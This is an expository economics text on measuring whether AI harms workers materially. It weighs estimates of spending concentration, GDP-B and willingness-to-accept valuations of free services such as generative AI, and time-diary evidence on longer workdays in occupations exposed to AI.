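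According to *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (Horwich, 2026), Moody's infers this spending from estimates of income and saving. It combines a Federal Reserve survey of household wealth with data on flows of financial assets to estimate how much each income group saves, then subtracts that saving from the group's income. Any error in estimated income or saving therefore becomes an error in spending. Moody's later adjusted its method for taxes, which lowered its estimate of the top tenth's share to 45.8 percent for 2025 (Advisor Perspectives, 2026).

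The economist Antoine Levy objects that even a 45.8 percent share of spending for the top tenth is implausible. Most estimates give that group between 30 and 37 percent of income after taxes and transfers, and people with high incomes save more than others. If the top tenth receives 37 percent of income and households as a whole save 5 percent of theirs, the top tenth would have to spend $43.50 for every $37 it receives to reach that share. Rich people can spend more than their income by selling shares or borrowing against them, but it is hard to believe that a tenth of the country does so on this scale. Zandi concedes that he is more confident in the rising trend than in the level.

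The government's spending survey gives a far lower figure, 22.9 percent in 2024. It probably understates the share, because people with very high incomes are reluctant to talk about their money. Hoham and Yang, in *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, find that the top fifth receives 47 percent of income in this survey but 60 percent in the Federal Reserve's, which covers the affluent better. The survey also captures less than 60 percent of the consumer spending in the national accounts. Part of that difference is deliberate, since the survey leaves out items such as employer-paid health insurance, but people also forget purchases, including media subscriptions.

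The spending that the survey misses can't easily close the gap between the two estimates. If the survey captures $60 of every $100 spent, the top tenth reports about $14 of that $60. It would have to account for about $32 of the missing $40 to reach the Moody's share.

| Estimate | Top tenth's share | Top fifth's share | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's Analytics | 45.8% (2025) | 60% (year to early 2026) | Strong rise since 1989 |
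| Hoham and Yang | not estimated | 57% (2020 to mid-2025) | Up from 53% in the 1990s |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis prototype | 25.7% (2023) | not given here | 26.3% in 2000 |
| Government spending survey | 22.9% (2024) | 39% (2025) | Little change |

The prototype scales the survey's answers in each category up to the national accounts and estimates the items that the survey leaves out. This corrects the total for a category such as restaurants, but not necessarily how it is split between rich and poor. Pantheon Macroeconomics (2026) puts the top fifth's share at a stable 40 percent over 25 years. The true share of the top tenth probably lies well inside the range from 23 to 46 percent, and nobody knows it precisely enough to detect a one- or two-point change caused by AI.

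The New York Fed's *Tracking the K‑Shaped Economy* (2026) measures spending more directly, using a panel of 200,000 shoppers to follow retail purchases other than cars. When spending is adjusted for inflation with a separate price index for each income group, only households earning more than $125,000 had consistent growth after January 2023. Those earning less than $40,000 cut their real spending and returned to the starting level only in mid-2024. Much of the gap opened in 2023, soon after pandemic support expired, so AI is an unlikely cause. The data also leave out much of what the rich spend on travel, restaurants and entertainment.

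Even a perfect measure of the top tenth's share of spending could mislead. Workers' share of spending, like the labor share, can fall without any worker losing anything. A stock market crash could also make workers appear to be catching up when they are no better off. *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the top fifth owns almost 90 percent of shares and mutual funds, and that rising stock prices have supported its spending, so a crash would probably reduce its share of spending.

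### Whether spending inequality follows income inequality

Economists have long disagreed about whether growing income inequality has produced a similar rise in consumption inequality. People save in good years and borrow in bad ones, so if income inequality rises mainly because incomes swing more from year to year, the gap in spending may hardly change. People whose pay falls permanently, however, eventually have to spend less. A stable distribution of spending would therefore be reassuring, but only if the data were reliable.

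The spending survey shows almost no change in the top fifth's share in 35 years. Advisor Perspectives calls this flat line "especially suspect" because the survey misses so much high-end income. Hoham and Yang, who follow the Moody's method with an adjustment for taxes, find that between the 1990s and the 2020s the top fifth's share of earnings rose from 54 to 60 percent, its share of wealth from 61 to 71 percent, and its share of consumption from 53 to 57 percent. On these figures, spending inequality has risen with income inequality, but by less. Like the Moody's figures, this result is uncertain because it depends on subtracting savings from income.

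Total consumer spending is also a weaker warning sign when the rich account for more of it. In simulations by Hoham and Yang, a weak labor market then reduces total spending less, because the rich rely more on returns from assets than on wages. If AI raised those returns while cutting pay, total spending could keep growing even as workers suffered large losses.

### How long spending can hold up after pay falls

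The translator who is $100 short every month can keep buying the same things for a year if she has $1,200 in savings. A credit card, a loan from her parents or a government benefit would give her longer. During that time, a spending survey would show no loss, although her position is getting worse every month.

Consumer spending in the United States may be rising while many households become worse off. *Americans Spend as if They Aren't Anxious About Costs* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes The Economist's figures that real consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 4.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and that almost 90 percent of voters in the midterm elections ranked affordability as a crucial or major issue. Real hourly pay fell by 0.7 percent over the year to September, according to *美国前1%家庭，已坐拥32.5%财富* by the Chinese financial publisher 格隆 (2026). Spending by the rich or borrowing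 by everyone else could explain why spending rose while pay fell.

PBS News' *Bessent said the K-shaped economy ‘is over.’* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent declared in August 2026 that the economy was no longer K-shaped. The same month, Liebergen's *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing* (2026) described data showing a shrinking gap, but also economists' warnings that credit use might make those data misleading. If poorer households are keeping up by borrowing, the narrower gap is falsely reassuring.

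Public transfers can also delay the fall in spending, and unlike debt they don't have to be repaid. In Hoham and Yang's simulations, a rise in unemployment from 4 to 6 percent has only a small effect on total spending, because people who lose their jobs receive unemployment compensation and other support. If a benefit fully compensates a household, the household suffers no material loss while the benefit lasts. But it may still have lost security, because its spending now depends on a rule that a government can change.

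Savings can't support most households for long. Barr cites Federal Reserve data in which the bottom half of American households hold less than 3 percent of the country's wealth. 格隆 puts their share at 2.3 percent of $195.9 trillion. That averages about $65,000 for each of about 69 million households, but much of it is tied up in homes, cars and pensions, and many households have far less.

Suppose a tenth of the $65,000, or $6,500, is money the household can spend at once. A worker in the ten-household economy would need an extra $2,500 a year to keep buying the same goods as before, so the money would last about two and a half years. A household that lost its whole income would use up the money in less than two months, since the poorer two fifths of American households spend about $3,700 a month. Spending surveys would therefore detect mass layoffs fairly quickly, but they could miss a gradual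 decline in pay for years.

Comparing each household's spending with its income would reveal the strain sooner. The size of the gap alone is hard to interpret. In 2025, the lowest-income fifth of American households reported spending an average of $37,935 on an average income of $18,125, but some were retired people living on savings or students living on loans, and others probably under-reported their income. A growing gap among working-age people in exposed occupations would be much stronger evidence of strain, especially if the same households were also missing loan or rent payments.

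## Choice experiments on free goods and GDP-B

Choice experiments can value free services, such as AI tutors, that spending surveys and price indices largely miss.

### Consumer surplus and willingness to accept

Suppose five people use a free translation app. To give it up for a month, they would need to be paid at least $100, $40, $15, $5 and $2. Each amount is that person's willingness to accept (WTA). The amounts form a demand curve because they show how many people would use the app at any given price. Since the app is free, consumer surplus is the sum of these amounts, $162 a month, but the app adds nothing to consumer spending in GDP.

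If the company had charged $10 a month, only the first three people would have subscribed. They would have paid $30 in total and kept a surplus of $125 ($90, $30 and $5). Making the app free lowers GDP by $30 and raises surplus by $37, because the three subscribers save $30 and the two new users gain $7. Brynjolfsson (2025) gives the switch from Britannica to Wikipedia as a real case in *GDP-B*, a set of conference slides. Conversely, if a company starts charging for a service that used to be free, GDP rises and surplus falls, so surplus can reveal a loss that GDP records as growth.

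A person's willingness to accept (WTA) payment for giving up a paid service is already net of its price. A user who values an app at $100 and pays $10 for it would accept $90 to give it up, because she would also save the fee.

Economists could instead ask about willingness to pay, the most a person would give to get the service. Income limits that answer. A family with $20 to spare can't offer more than $20 for a tutor, but it could refuse $200 to give one up. The two questions often produce very different values for the same good. Researchers who study free goods mostly ask about willingness to accept (WTA), because people already have access to the goods.

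### How GDP-B adds surplus to growth

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, in *GDP-B*, turn these valuations into a growth rate. They define a household's WTA for a free good as

WTA = c(u, p, 0) − c(u, p, z)

Here c is the least the household must spend at prices p to reach the living standard u, either without the free good or with the amount z it now uses. If a family lives on $3,500 a month with AI and would need $3,600 to live as well without it, its WTA is $100 a month.

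The simpler of their two methods adds everyone's WTA to GDP before calculating growth:

GDP-B growth = (T₁ ÷ T₀) ÷ P

T is GDP in current dollars plus the total willingness to accept (WTA) of all users, and P is the GDP price index in the later year divided by the index in the earlier year.

To value Facebook, the researchers offered 2,885 American users between $1 and $1,000 to stop using it for a month. They told participants that they would carry out the choice of one person in 200, and checked online that the people they paid stayed off Facebook. The median willingness to accept was $42.17 a month, or $506 a year. With 202 million users, that adds $102 billion to a GDP of $19.39 trillion in 2017. From 2003, the year before Facebook's launch, to 2017, GDP-B grew by 29.5 percent and ordinary real GDP by 28.8 percent, a difference of 0.05 percentage points a year.

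The other method measures the gain in welfare between two years. It adds

- ½ × (w₀ + w₁) × (z₁ − z₀) for a free good that people already used
- w₁ × z₁ + ½ × (w* − w₁) × z₁ for a new free good

In both terms, z is the amount people use, w is what a unit is worth to them, and 0 and 1 stand for the earlier and later year. The reservation price, w*, is the price at which nobody would have used the good in the earlier year. For a new good that people pay for, GDP already includes the first part of the second term and misses only the part with the reservation price. Dividing the total gain by the earlier year's GDP, valued at the later year's prices, gives roughly the number of percentage points to add to growth.

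For Facebook, the researchers estimate a reservation price of $2,152 a year in 2003 dollars, or $2,792 in 2017 dollars. Half the difference between $2,792 and $506 is $1,143 per user, or $231 billion across all users, which adds 0.11 points a year to growth. This excludes the first part of the term, the $506 itself, which would add another 0.05 points.

The reservation price is hard to estimate because nobody faced it. The researchers fitted a straight line to the answers but left out the lowest and highest offers. Including them raises the reservation price to $8,126 and Facebook's contribution to 0.37 points a year. Using a common rule of thumb, twice the median WTA, lowers the reservation price to $780 and the contribution to about 0.02 points. An early draft, *The Digital Economy, GDP and Consumer Welfare*, put the contribution at nearly 0.5 points. These differences are large compared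 with actual GDP growth of 1.83 percent a year.

The same team asked 213 Dutch students how much money they would need to give up their smartphone cameras for a month, and sealed some of the cameras with tape that would break if peeled off. The median answer was about €68, roughly what one manufacturer charged for a new pair of cameras. According to the paper's abstract, better smartphones add about 0.63 points a year to welfare growth. However, the paper's worked calculation raises Dutch growth over nine years from 9.5 to 11.4 percent, or 0.21 points a year, and its listed assumptions support this lower figure. The abstract of the journal version of *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) gives no percentages.

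### What generative AI is worth to its users

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed 1,491 American adults who used generative AI in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, for one month in exchange for one sum, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

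Someone who accepts $50 shows only that her WTA is $50 or less. But chance decided who saw which offer, so the seven groups should be alike, and the share of people who refuse each offer traces a demand curve. The researchers fit a smooth curve called a logit to the answers:

share who accept $p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(α + β ln p)))

The number α determines how many people accept $1, and β determines how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. The median WTA is e^(−α/β), the offer p that half of all users accept. The mean WTA is the area under the curve that shows the share of users who refuse each offer. For example, if 29 percent of users would refuse $100, the hundredth dollar adds 29 cents to the mean. The researchers calculate this area only up to $500, their highest offer.

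The mean and median for March 2026 imply that α is about −1.0 and β about 0.41, which produces this curve:

| Offer for one month without AI | Share of users who refuse |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 18% |

About a quarter of users would give up AI for a dollar, while others would turn down $500, so the mean valuation is much higher than the median.

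| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users in the U.S. | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The last row is the mean times the number of users times 12. Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion came from higher valuations, $20 billion from additional users and $5 billion from the combination of the two. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. Individual valuations fell slightly after March, so the number of users must have grown by more than 6 percent.

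Such totals depend heavily on the number of users. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson's earlier estimate of $97 billion, which used the same $98 mean but counted only 82 million users.

How often people use AI is the strongest predictor of how much they value it. The median valuation was about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent users, after adjusting for other characteristics. Using AI for work added about $9. Income had little effect once the researchers accounted for how people use AI.

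### How far to trust the AI figures

Using the median instead of the mean would reduce the 2026 surplus from $172 billion to about $16 billion. The Facebook study used medians so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the result. In principle, the mean is the right figure for a total, because the amount all users would need equals their number times the mean. But the choice affects the conclusion that consumers capture most of the gains from AI. Worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI was about $14 billion in 2025, far below $172 billion but close to $16 billion.

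The mean also depends heavily on the $500 cap. With the same curve, a cap of $200 would give a mean of about $65, and a cap of $1,000 about $200. Because β is below one, the mean grows without limit as the cap rises. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider their cap conservative, since 12 percent of respondents refused even $500. But the fitted curve implies that about 18 percent would refuse, so it probably overstates how much offers near the cap add to the mean.

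None of the AI users had to give anything up, and answers to hypothetical questions can be too high or too low. For Facebook, Brynjolfsson reports that people asked for more money when the offer was real than when it was hypothetical, so the AI figures could be too low. A real experiment would be difficult because researchers can check whether someone logs in to Facebook but can't easily check that she avoids every AI tool.

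Another comparison suggests the answers are quite noisy. In surveys from December 2024 and March 2025, Brynjolfsson's team found a median WTA of $25 a month for ChatGPT alone. Losing all AI tools should be at least as bad as losing one, yet the median for all tools was only $3.39 in July 2025, and $0.52 in a smaller survey in late 2024. The slides describe the ChatGPT result as very preliminary. Even so, a change of a few dollars between surveys may be weak evidence of whether AI has become more useful.

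All these respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. The researchers matched the sample to the American population by age, sex and ethnicity, but people who take online surveys may be more comfortable with AI than other users. If this bias stays the same, the estimated changes over time are more reliable than the estimated level, but the bias might change if AI spreads to people who rarely go online.

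Multiplying a monthly value by 12 may also give the wrong annual value. The Facebook paper cites the team's 2019 experiments as evidence that people value a year at about ten times a month, but a later paper by some of the same researchers cites them as evidence that people value a year at more than 12 times a month. The average AI user gains $1,245 a year if the multiple is ten and $1,494 if it is 12.

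The survey's one clear advantage as an indicator of harm is speed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab published results from March and July of the same year, and Brynjolfsson proposes in his slides to publish GDP-B annually at first and quarterly later. The survey is much worse at showing who lost. Its questions covered income, education and whether people use AI for their jobs, but not occupation, so the results can't separate translators from nurses. It also excluded everyone who had never used AI. About 20 percent of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that technology would eliminate their jobs within five years, but the paper does not report whether they valued AI differently.

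### Surplus set against lost pay

At the 2026 values, AI is worth $1,494 a year to the average user and about $138 to the median user. After AI arrives, a worker in the ten-household economy would need $2,500 more to buy what they bought last year. The average user's value equals 60 percent of that gap, and the median user's equals 6 percent.

A household with two average users would have a combined surplus of $2,988, which is more than the gap. The 12 percent of users who refused $500 to give up AI for a month value it at more than $6,000 a year. If the survey measured their valuations accurately, some workers could lose pay and still prefer their new position.

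However, adding the surplus to the worker's pay would count some gains twice. The $2,500 figure already includes the $9,500 she saves because tutoring, accounting and translation became cheaper. If she lost AI, she would pay people for these services again or do without them, so her WTA includes much of the same saving. Only her gain from using more of these services than before is additional. If the price index had tracked human tutors' fees and left out the saving, much more of the surplus would be additional.

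The worker can't pay rent with her surplus, even if it is measured correctly. The $1,494 is what someone would have to pay her to stop using AI, and outside an experiment nobody makes that offer. She can't save the surplus or borrow against it either, so she must still cut $2,000 from her essentials, however much she enjoys the free services.

GDP-B can give false reassurance about material loss because T, the total in its growth formula, combines money a household can spend with value it can't exchange for anything else. This total is reasonable for an economist who wants to know whether people are better off by their own judgment, but less useful for a government that wants to know how many families will fall behind on their bills.

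WTA also doesn't show whether a person is better off than before AI, because she can need a lot of money to give up AI now and still prefer her earlier life. Researchers could instead describe both situations, including pay, prices and available services, and ask which she would choose. Her answer would account for both lost pay and free services, but it would be hypothetical, and people may remember the past as better or worse than it was.

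The surplus is also modest compared with what workers would lose from a small fall in their share of national income. In a $29.3 trillion economy, the size of the United States in 2024, a fall of one percentage point in the labor share leaves workers with $293 billion a year less than they would have received at the old share. That is more than the estimated $183 billion gain to AI users, some of whom live on profits.

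### Do free services narrow inequality?

In *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) argue that free digital services make welfare more equal. They surveyed 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries and offered each between $5 and $100 to leave Facebook for a month. Each choice had a 2 percent chance of being carried out. The median willingness to accept (WTA) was $31, ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway.

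To value nine other services, the researchers showed people three options at a time and asked which they would mind losing most and which least. These choices gave the values of Google Search, YouTube, WhatsApp and the others relative to Facebook, which the researchers converted into dollars using the results of the Facebook experiment. The ten services together were worth $2.52 trillion a year, about 6 percent of the 13 countries' combined GDP.

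Respondents minded losing Google Search for a month more than not meeting friends in person. People can still call or message their friends during that month, so this ranking doesn't show that a search engine matters more to them than their friends do.

Users in poorer countries valued the services at fewer dollars but at a larger share of income. For every extra $10,000 of GDP per person, the value of the ten services as a share of GDP per person was lower by 2.1 percentage points when countries with more users were given more weight. Without that weighting, the difference was 1.1 points, and the statistical evidence for it is weak. Within countries, users in poor areas valued Facebook at about as many dollars as users in rich areas, so it was worth more relative to their income. The researchers inferred wealth from where users lived, which could obscure differences between individuals.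 Four of the eight authors worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and a fifth did so during the research.

A wage loss could go unnoticed in this result. Suppose a cleaner earns $20,000 and a manager $200,000, and each then gains free services they value at $3,000 a year. Counting the services, the manager has 8.8 times as much as the cleaner instead of ten times. Now suppose the cleaner's pay also falls to $18,000. Her pay and the services together come to $21,000, 5 percent more than she had at first, and the manager has 9.7 times as much, still less than the original ten. Her total and the gap have both improved, although she has $2,000 less to spend on rent and food.

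In the ten-household economy, free services would narrow inequality only slightly. The owner's income rises from five times a worker's to 11 times. If each household gained the average AI surplus, the ratio would be 10.6. Free services reduce inequality more when incomes hold steady than when the pay of a whole group falls.

Access to AI may also be less equal than access to free search. Brynjolfsson points out in his slides that a billionaire gets the same search engine as everyone else. But a quarter of the AI users in the 2026 survey had a paid subscription, which typically buys better models or more use. The poorest users may therefore gain less from AI than the results for older services suggest.

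A dollar also matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Suppose an AI tutor helps two children equally, but one family needs grocery money and would give the tutor up for $50, while a rich family would want $200. The rich child's gain would then count four times as much in total surplus. Total surplus would also fall if families became poorer and accepted smaller offers, even if the tutor helped just as much.

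This objection doesn't undermine the 13-country result. If poor and rich users ask for the same amount to give up a service, the poor users are refusing money they need more, so the service probably matters more to them. Comparing one person's surplus with her own lost pay also avoids most of the problem, because a dollar of either matters about equally to her. The problem is greatest when analysts add up surplus across rich and poor people and compare the total with workers' losses.

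### When a high valuation is not a gain

Suppose the translator's agency now expects her to edit machine translations instead of writing her own. Her pay has fallen from $4,000 to $3,500 a month, and she can't do the work without AI. She would need at least $3,500 to give up AI for a month, so she refuses the survey's highest offer of $500, and the calculation counts $500 as her surplus. Her pay and surplus add up to $4,000, as if she had lost nothing. She values AI highly because she needs it to do her job, even though it is also the reason her pay fell.

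This kind of dependence could account for part of the higher valuations among people who use AI for work, but the survey can't show how much. Some of them surely earn more or finish earlier because of AI. The survey question correctly measures what these users would lose if AI disappeared tomorrow. To learn whether AI helped them, researchers would need to know what these users earned and could do before it arrived.

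A valuation can also rise because the alternatives have disappeared. While human tutors are easy to find, a parent might accept $60 to give up an AI tutor. If the human tutors leave the profession, she might want $200, even if the AI has not improved. The GDP-B paper argues that GDP already records the loss when free services replace paid ones, because spending on the old service falls. But the fall in spending doesn't include the surplus people got from the old service.

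People can value access to a service that they wish nobody used. Leonardo Bursztyn and co-authors make this argument about social media, where a person who quits alone misses out on what friends are doing. AI could create similar traps in the job market. Suppose ten people apply for one job, and employers prefer applications that AI has polished. Each applicant would have to be paid $30 to give up AI while the others kept it, so an experiment would measure $300 of surplus. If all ten gave it up together, each would have the same chance of getting the job as before, and none would have to spend time on the software.

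Researchers could detect such a trap by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up the service if everyone else gave it up too. If that amount is much lower than what they would need to quit on their own, part of the measured surplus comes from the fear of being left out. If people would pay for everyone to stop, the service makes its users worse off as a group.

Lack of self-control raises a similar doubt. Brynjolfsson's slides cite an estimate by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that it causes 31 percent of social media use. *The Digital Welfare of Nations* acknowledges that addiction and harm to other people could make total welfare differ from the sum of individual valuations. It argues that GDP has the same weakness, because it also counts purchases that people regret or that harm others, and that choice experiments could measure these side effects. This is a fair defense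 of GDP-B against GDP, but GDP-B still cannot reveal harms that both indicators miss.

### Whether to put free services in official statistics

Statistical agencies could value free services by what they cost to provide instead of by what users would need to be paid to give them up. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, treat free content as barter, in which people exchange their attention or data for entertainment, information or AI services. They value the content at its production cost, as national accountants do for many other services without a market price. By this measure, free content of all kinds, including AI, adds 0.22 percentage points a year to real GDP growth from 2022 to 2025, compared with 0.09 points from 1995 to 2022.

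Much of the recent increase depends on an assumption about prices. Their price index for AI content falls by 41 percent a year, largely because they base half of it on how quickly AI training datasets have grown. A larger dataset does not necessarily make a chatbot proportionally better for its users.

This method reveals little about welfare, and Nakamura and colleagues do not claim that it does. But unlike the WTA surveys, it separates household use of free services from business use. If a firm sells more output because it uses a free chatbot, GDP already includes that output. Almost half of the respondents in the 2026 AI survey used AI for work, so adding their full WTA to GDP would probably count some output twice.

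Schreyer (2019), in *Accounting for Free Digital Services and Household Production*, fits choice experiments into the national accounts differently. Facebook's advertising revenue in 2017 was about $25 per user worldwide, far below the $506 that the median American user would have had to be paid to give it up for the year. Schreyer explains the gap by treating users as producers of their own leisure, who combine their time, a computer and access to Facebook much as a family combines time, a stove and ingredients to make dinner. Subtracting the cost of the computer leaves about $499 of the $506 as the value of the user's time, or $2.05 for each of the 243 hours spent on Facebook.

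When Schreyer adds this leisure to GDP, the total grows between 0.04 percentage points a year more slowly and about 0.2 points faster than GDP alone, depending on how much more useful Facebook becomes as more people join. He has no good evidence for that effect, so it is uncertain whether the adjustment raises or lowers growth.

He also warns against putting such estimates into the official figures. If statisticians treated time on social media as self-employment, they would define away unemployment, because a person who lost her job and spent the day online would count as working. Many people already think official figures understate inflation, and they could lose trust in an agency that told them their own leisure had made them richer.

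Schreyer is particularly concerned about official price indices that governments and unions use to adjust pensions or negotiate wages. Suppose a worker earns $40,000 and the prices of everything she buys rise by 3.7 percent in a year. She would need $41,480 to buy the same things. If the price index also counted a new $1,494 surplus from AI as a fall in her cost of living, the two changes would nearly cancel out. A contract that linked her pay to the index would give her no raise, although her rent and groceries had gone up.

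## Time diaries

People can make up for lower pay by working longer. Suppose a worker in the ten-household economy used to earn her $50,000 by working 2,000 hours a year at $25 an hour, and now earns $20 an hour. Everything she bought last year would cost $42,500 at the new prices. She can still afford all of it if she works 2,125 hours, about two and a half more each week. Her income and spending then show no material loss, but she has less free time.

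If a salaried worker's hours increase but her salary doesn't, hourly pay figures will reveal the loss only if they count her hours correctly, and her hours may not be counted at all. If her employer pays her $800 a week and starts to expect 44 hours instead of 40, her hourly pay falls from $20 to $18.18, a cut of 9 percent. If the employer keeps reporting a standard 40-hour week, the figures will show no change.

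### How a diary is collected

The main American source is the American Time Use Survey, which began in 2003. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) describes the method. Interviewers telephone one person aged 15 or over in each sampled household and go through the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. They ask how long each activity lasted. They also ask where the person was and who else was there, except for private activities such as sleeping and washing. Coders then sort the activities into categories.

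Pabilonia and Vernon (2025), in *How did the remote work revolution change our work and leisure time?*, call diaries the gold standard for tracking how people spend their time. People asked how many hours they worked last week may misremember or give the answer they think sounds best. In a diary, their activities must add up to exactly 24 hours, so they can't overstate their work without understating something else.

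Each person describes only one day. Researchers often multiply that day's hours by seven to estimate weekly hours, so someone who describes a Sunday off seems to work zero hours a week, and someone who describes a nine-hour Tuesday seems to work 63. These errors largely cancel out in big groups but not in small ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics generally treats 77 diaries as the minimum for a reliable average, but weekly work hours vary so much between diaries that an average from 77 diaries would still have a margin of error of about seven hours either way.

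The survey also records no secondary activities except childcare. If a parent asks a chatbot about her taxes while she cooks, the diary shows cooking. Paid work usually appears as a few long blocks, so a translator who now spends the day correcting machine translations has the same diary as before.

Diaries are better at measuring how much time free services take. If a parent has to sit beside her child for three hours a week to keep him working with a free AI tutor, her diary records those hours, but no price index does.

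### Longer days in exposed occupations

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 to study whether AI lengthens the workday. It excludes the technology sector to focus on people who use AI rather than build it. The main test uses 8,148 diaries to compare 2022 with 2023, the years before and after ChatGPT became widely available. It measures an occupation's exposure to AI by how much ChatGPT could help with its tasks.

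Work hours rose more in occupations with higher exposure. Compared with workers in an occupation at the 25th percentile of exposure, those in one at the 75th percentile gained 3.75 hours of work a week and lost 3.85 hours of leisure. These differences equal about 11 percent of average work time and 7 percent of average leisure. The work estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about 1 to 6.5 hours.

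Emory Business' *Artificial intelligence and the extended workday* (2025), published before the latest draft, described 3.5 hours as the effect of moving to a highly exposed job. But the survey interviews each person only once, so it can't show what happens to someone who changes jobs. The ChatGPT test compares different people in the same occupations before and after ChatGPT's release.

For the full two decades, Jiang and colleagues used another exposure score, based on how much an occupation's tasks overlapped with the text of influential AI patents. The same step up the ranking was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or 1.15 more when they compared each occupation with itself over time. Screen time barely changed. People gave up relaxation, travel and some of the time beyond seven hours a day that they spent on sleep, meals and personal care.

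Jiang and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that AI makes an hour of work more productive, which gives people more reason to work longer. Hours and hourly pay both rose more in occupations where AI mostly complements people's work than in those where it mostly replaces it. Within the same occupation, a step up in the ranking of how much AI complements the work was associated with 1.3 more hours a week, about 4 percent, and 2.3 percent higher hourly pay.

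If these figures are right, the longer day was not a hidden pay cut for the average worker. But Jiang and colleagues calculated hourly pay for people without an hourly wage by dividing their weekly earnings by the hours they say they usually work. If a salaried worker kept answering "40" while her day got longer, her true hourly pay would have fallen by about 1 percent.

Closer monitoring is another possible reason, because software that tracks effort gives employees a stronger incentive to work longer. Among 65 occupations that people can do from home, weekly hours after 2020 rose by 2.2 more in those at the 75th percentile for how applicable AI surveillance is than in those at the 25th. The self-employed, who have no employer to monitor them, showed no such pattern.

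The remaining explanation is that workers lack good alternatives. Workers who could easily find another job can take part of the gain from AI as free time, but others may have to accept whatever hours their employer sets. Jiang and colleagues found that employees in exposed occupations gave lower ratings on Glassdoor, an employer review website, but only by 0.026 points on a five-point scale.

Their comparison of local job markets is stronger evidence. As AI became more complementary to an occupation, the workweek grew by about 1.6 hours for most workers but only 0.8 hours where many employers competed to hire in that occupation. In a second comparison, the workweek grew by about 2 hours for most workers but did not grow where vacancies were most plentiful. Longer hours could therefore be an early sign of weak bargaining power, tracked alongside quits and the pay gain from changing jobs.

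### What else changed in 2023

The diaries don't record whether people used AI. Jiang and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which a third of organizations were using generative AI in 2023. Suppose the share of workers using it was 33 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations than in the less exposed ones. If AI lengthened only its users' workweeks, they would have had to work about 11 more hours a week on average to produce the 3.75-hour difference. That seems too much, unless AI also lengthened the workweeks of people who didn't use it, for example by raising what employers expected of everyone.

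The test also has only one year before the release and one after it, so it can't show whether hours in exposed occupations were already rising. Remote work is one reason they might have been. According to Axios' *Remote work continues to thrive* (2026), the share of American workers who did some or all of their work at home rose from 24 percent in 2019 to 34 percent in 2022 and then stayed fairly steady.

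The economist Makridis used the same survey in *The Allocation of Time and Remote Work* and found that, between 2018 and 2024, work time fell and leisure rose in occupations suited to remote work. According to his article in Fast Company Middle East, people in these jobs worked 28 minutes a day more than others in 2019, 57 minutes less in 2022 and 35 minutes less in 2023.

From 2022 to 2023, remote-capable jobs regained 22 minutes a day relative to others, or about 2.6 hours a week. That is more than two thirds of the increase that Jiang and colleagues link to ChatGPT over the same two years. Many of the occupations that AI can help with are desk jobs that can also be done from home. The study adjusts for trends in each industry and state, which should remove some of the overlap, but not for trends in remote work within an industry. AI could also have caused part of the rebound, and the diaries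 can't separate its effect from that of remote work. In either case, a worker exposed to AI could have worked longer in 2023 than in 2022 but still less than in 2019.

Pabilonia and Vernon compared employees' diaries from 2017–18 with those from 2023–24. Men's work time fell by 5 percent, from 6.44 to 6.12 hours a day averaged over the whole week, while women's did not clearly change. These figures include commuting, and a day at home saves 52 minutes of it. The share of men who worked only from home rose from 2–3 percent to 10 percent over the period, and the share of women rose to 14 percent. An analyst could therefore mistake an effect of remote work for a benefit of AI.

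The kind of person who works remotely may also have changed. Before the pandemic, fully remote workers did 42 minutes less paid work a day than on-site workers, but by 2023–24 the gap had closed. Average hours in an occupation with many remote workers could therefore rise even if AI had no effect. Pabilonia and Vernon also found that paid hours were longest on days when people worked in the office and then at home. On those days, men did 9.2 hours of paid work over a span of nearly 12 hours, compared with 8.8 hours of paid work on days spent entirely at the workplace.

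### Korean workers who save time

Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 workers in South Korea in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. They found that 51.8 percent had used generative AI for work, and 37.4 percent had done so in the previous week. The survey asked people to pick their main tasks and say how AI had changed the time each one took. Among those who had used AI in the previous week, working time fell by an average of 3.8 percent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, it fell by 1.4 percent. About half of the users saved almost no time, and a few saved more than a fifth of their time.

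Suh and Oh also asked users to rate their current output against an earlier level of 100. Time saved had almost no correlation with change in output (0.008). They conclude that workers take the savings mainly as leisure on the job, meaning more breaks and less effort for the same result. People who saved more time also reported larger gains in job satisfaction, even after adjusting for output.

Both steps of this argument have gaps. A correlation of zero means that people who saved a lot of time did not raise their output more than people who saved little, but average output could still have risen. Leisure's share of users' time at work rose by only 1.3 percentage points. It would have risen by at least 3 points if they had taken all the saved time as breaks and had been actively working for at least 80 percent of their time at work. Unless the workers' answers were inconsistent, most of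 the saved time must have gone elsewhere, perhaps into shorter days or new tasks.

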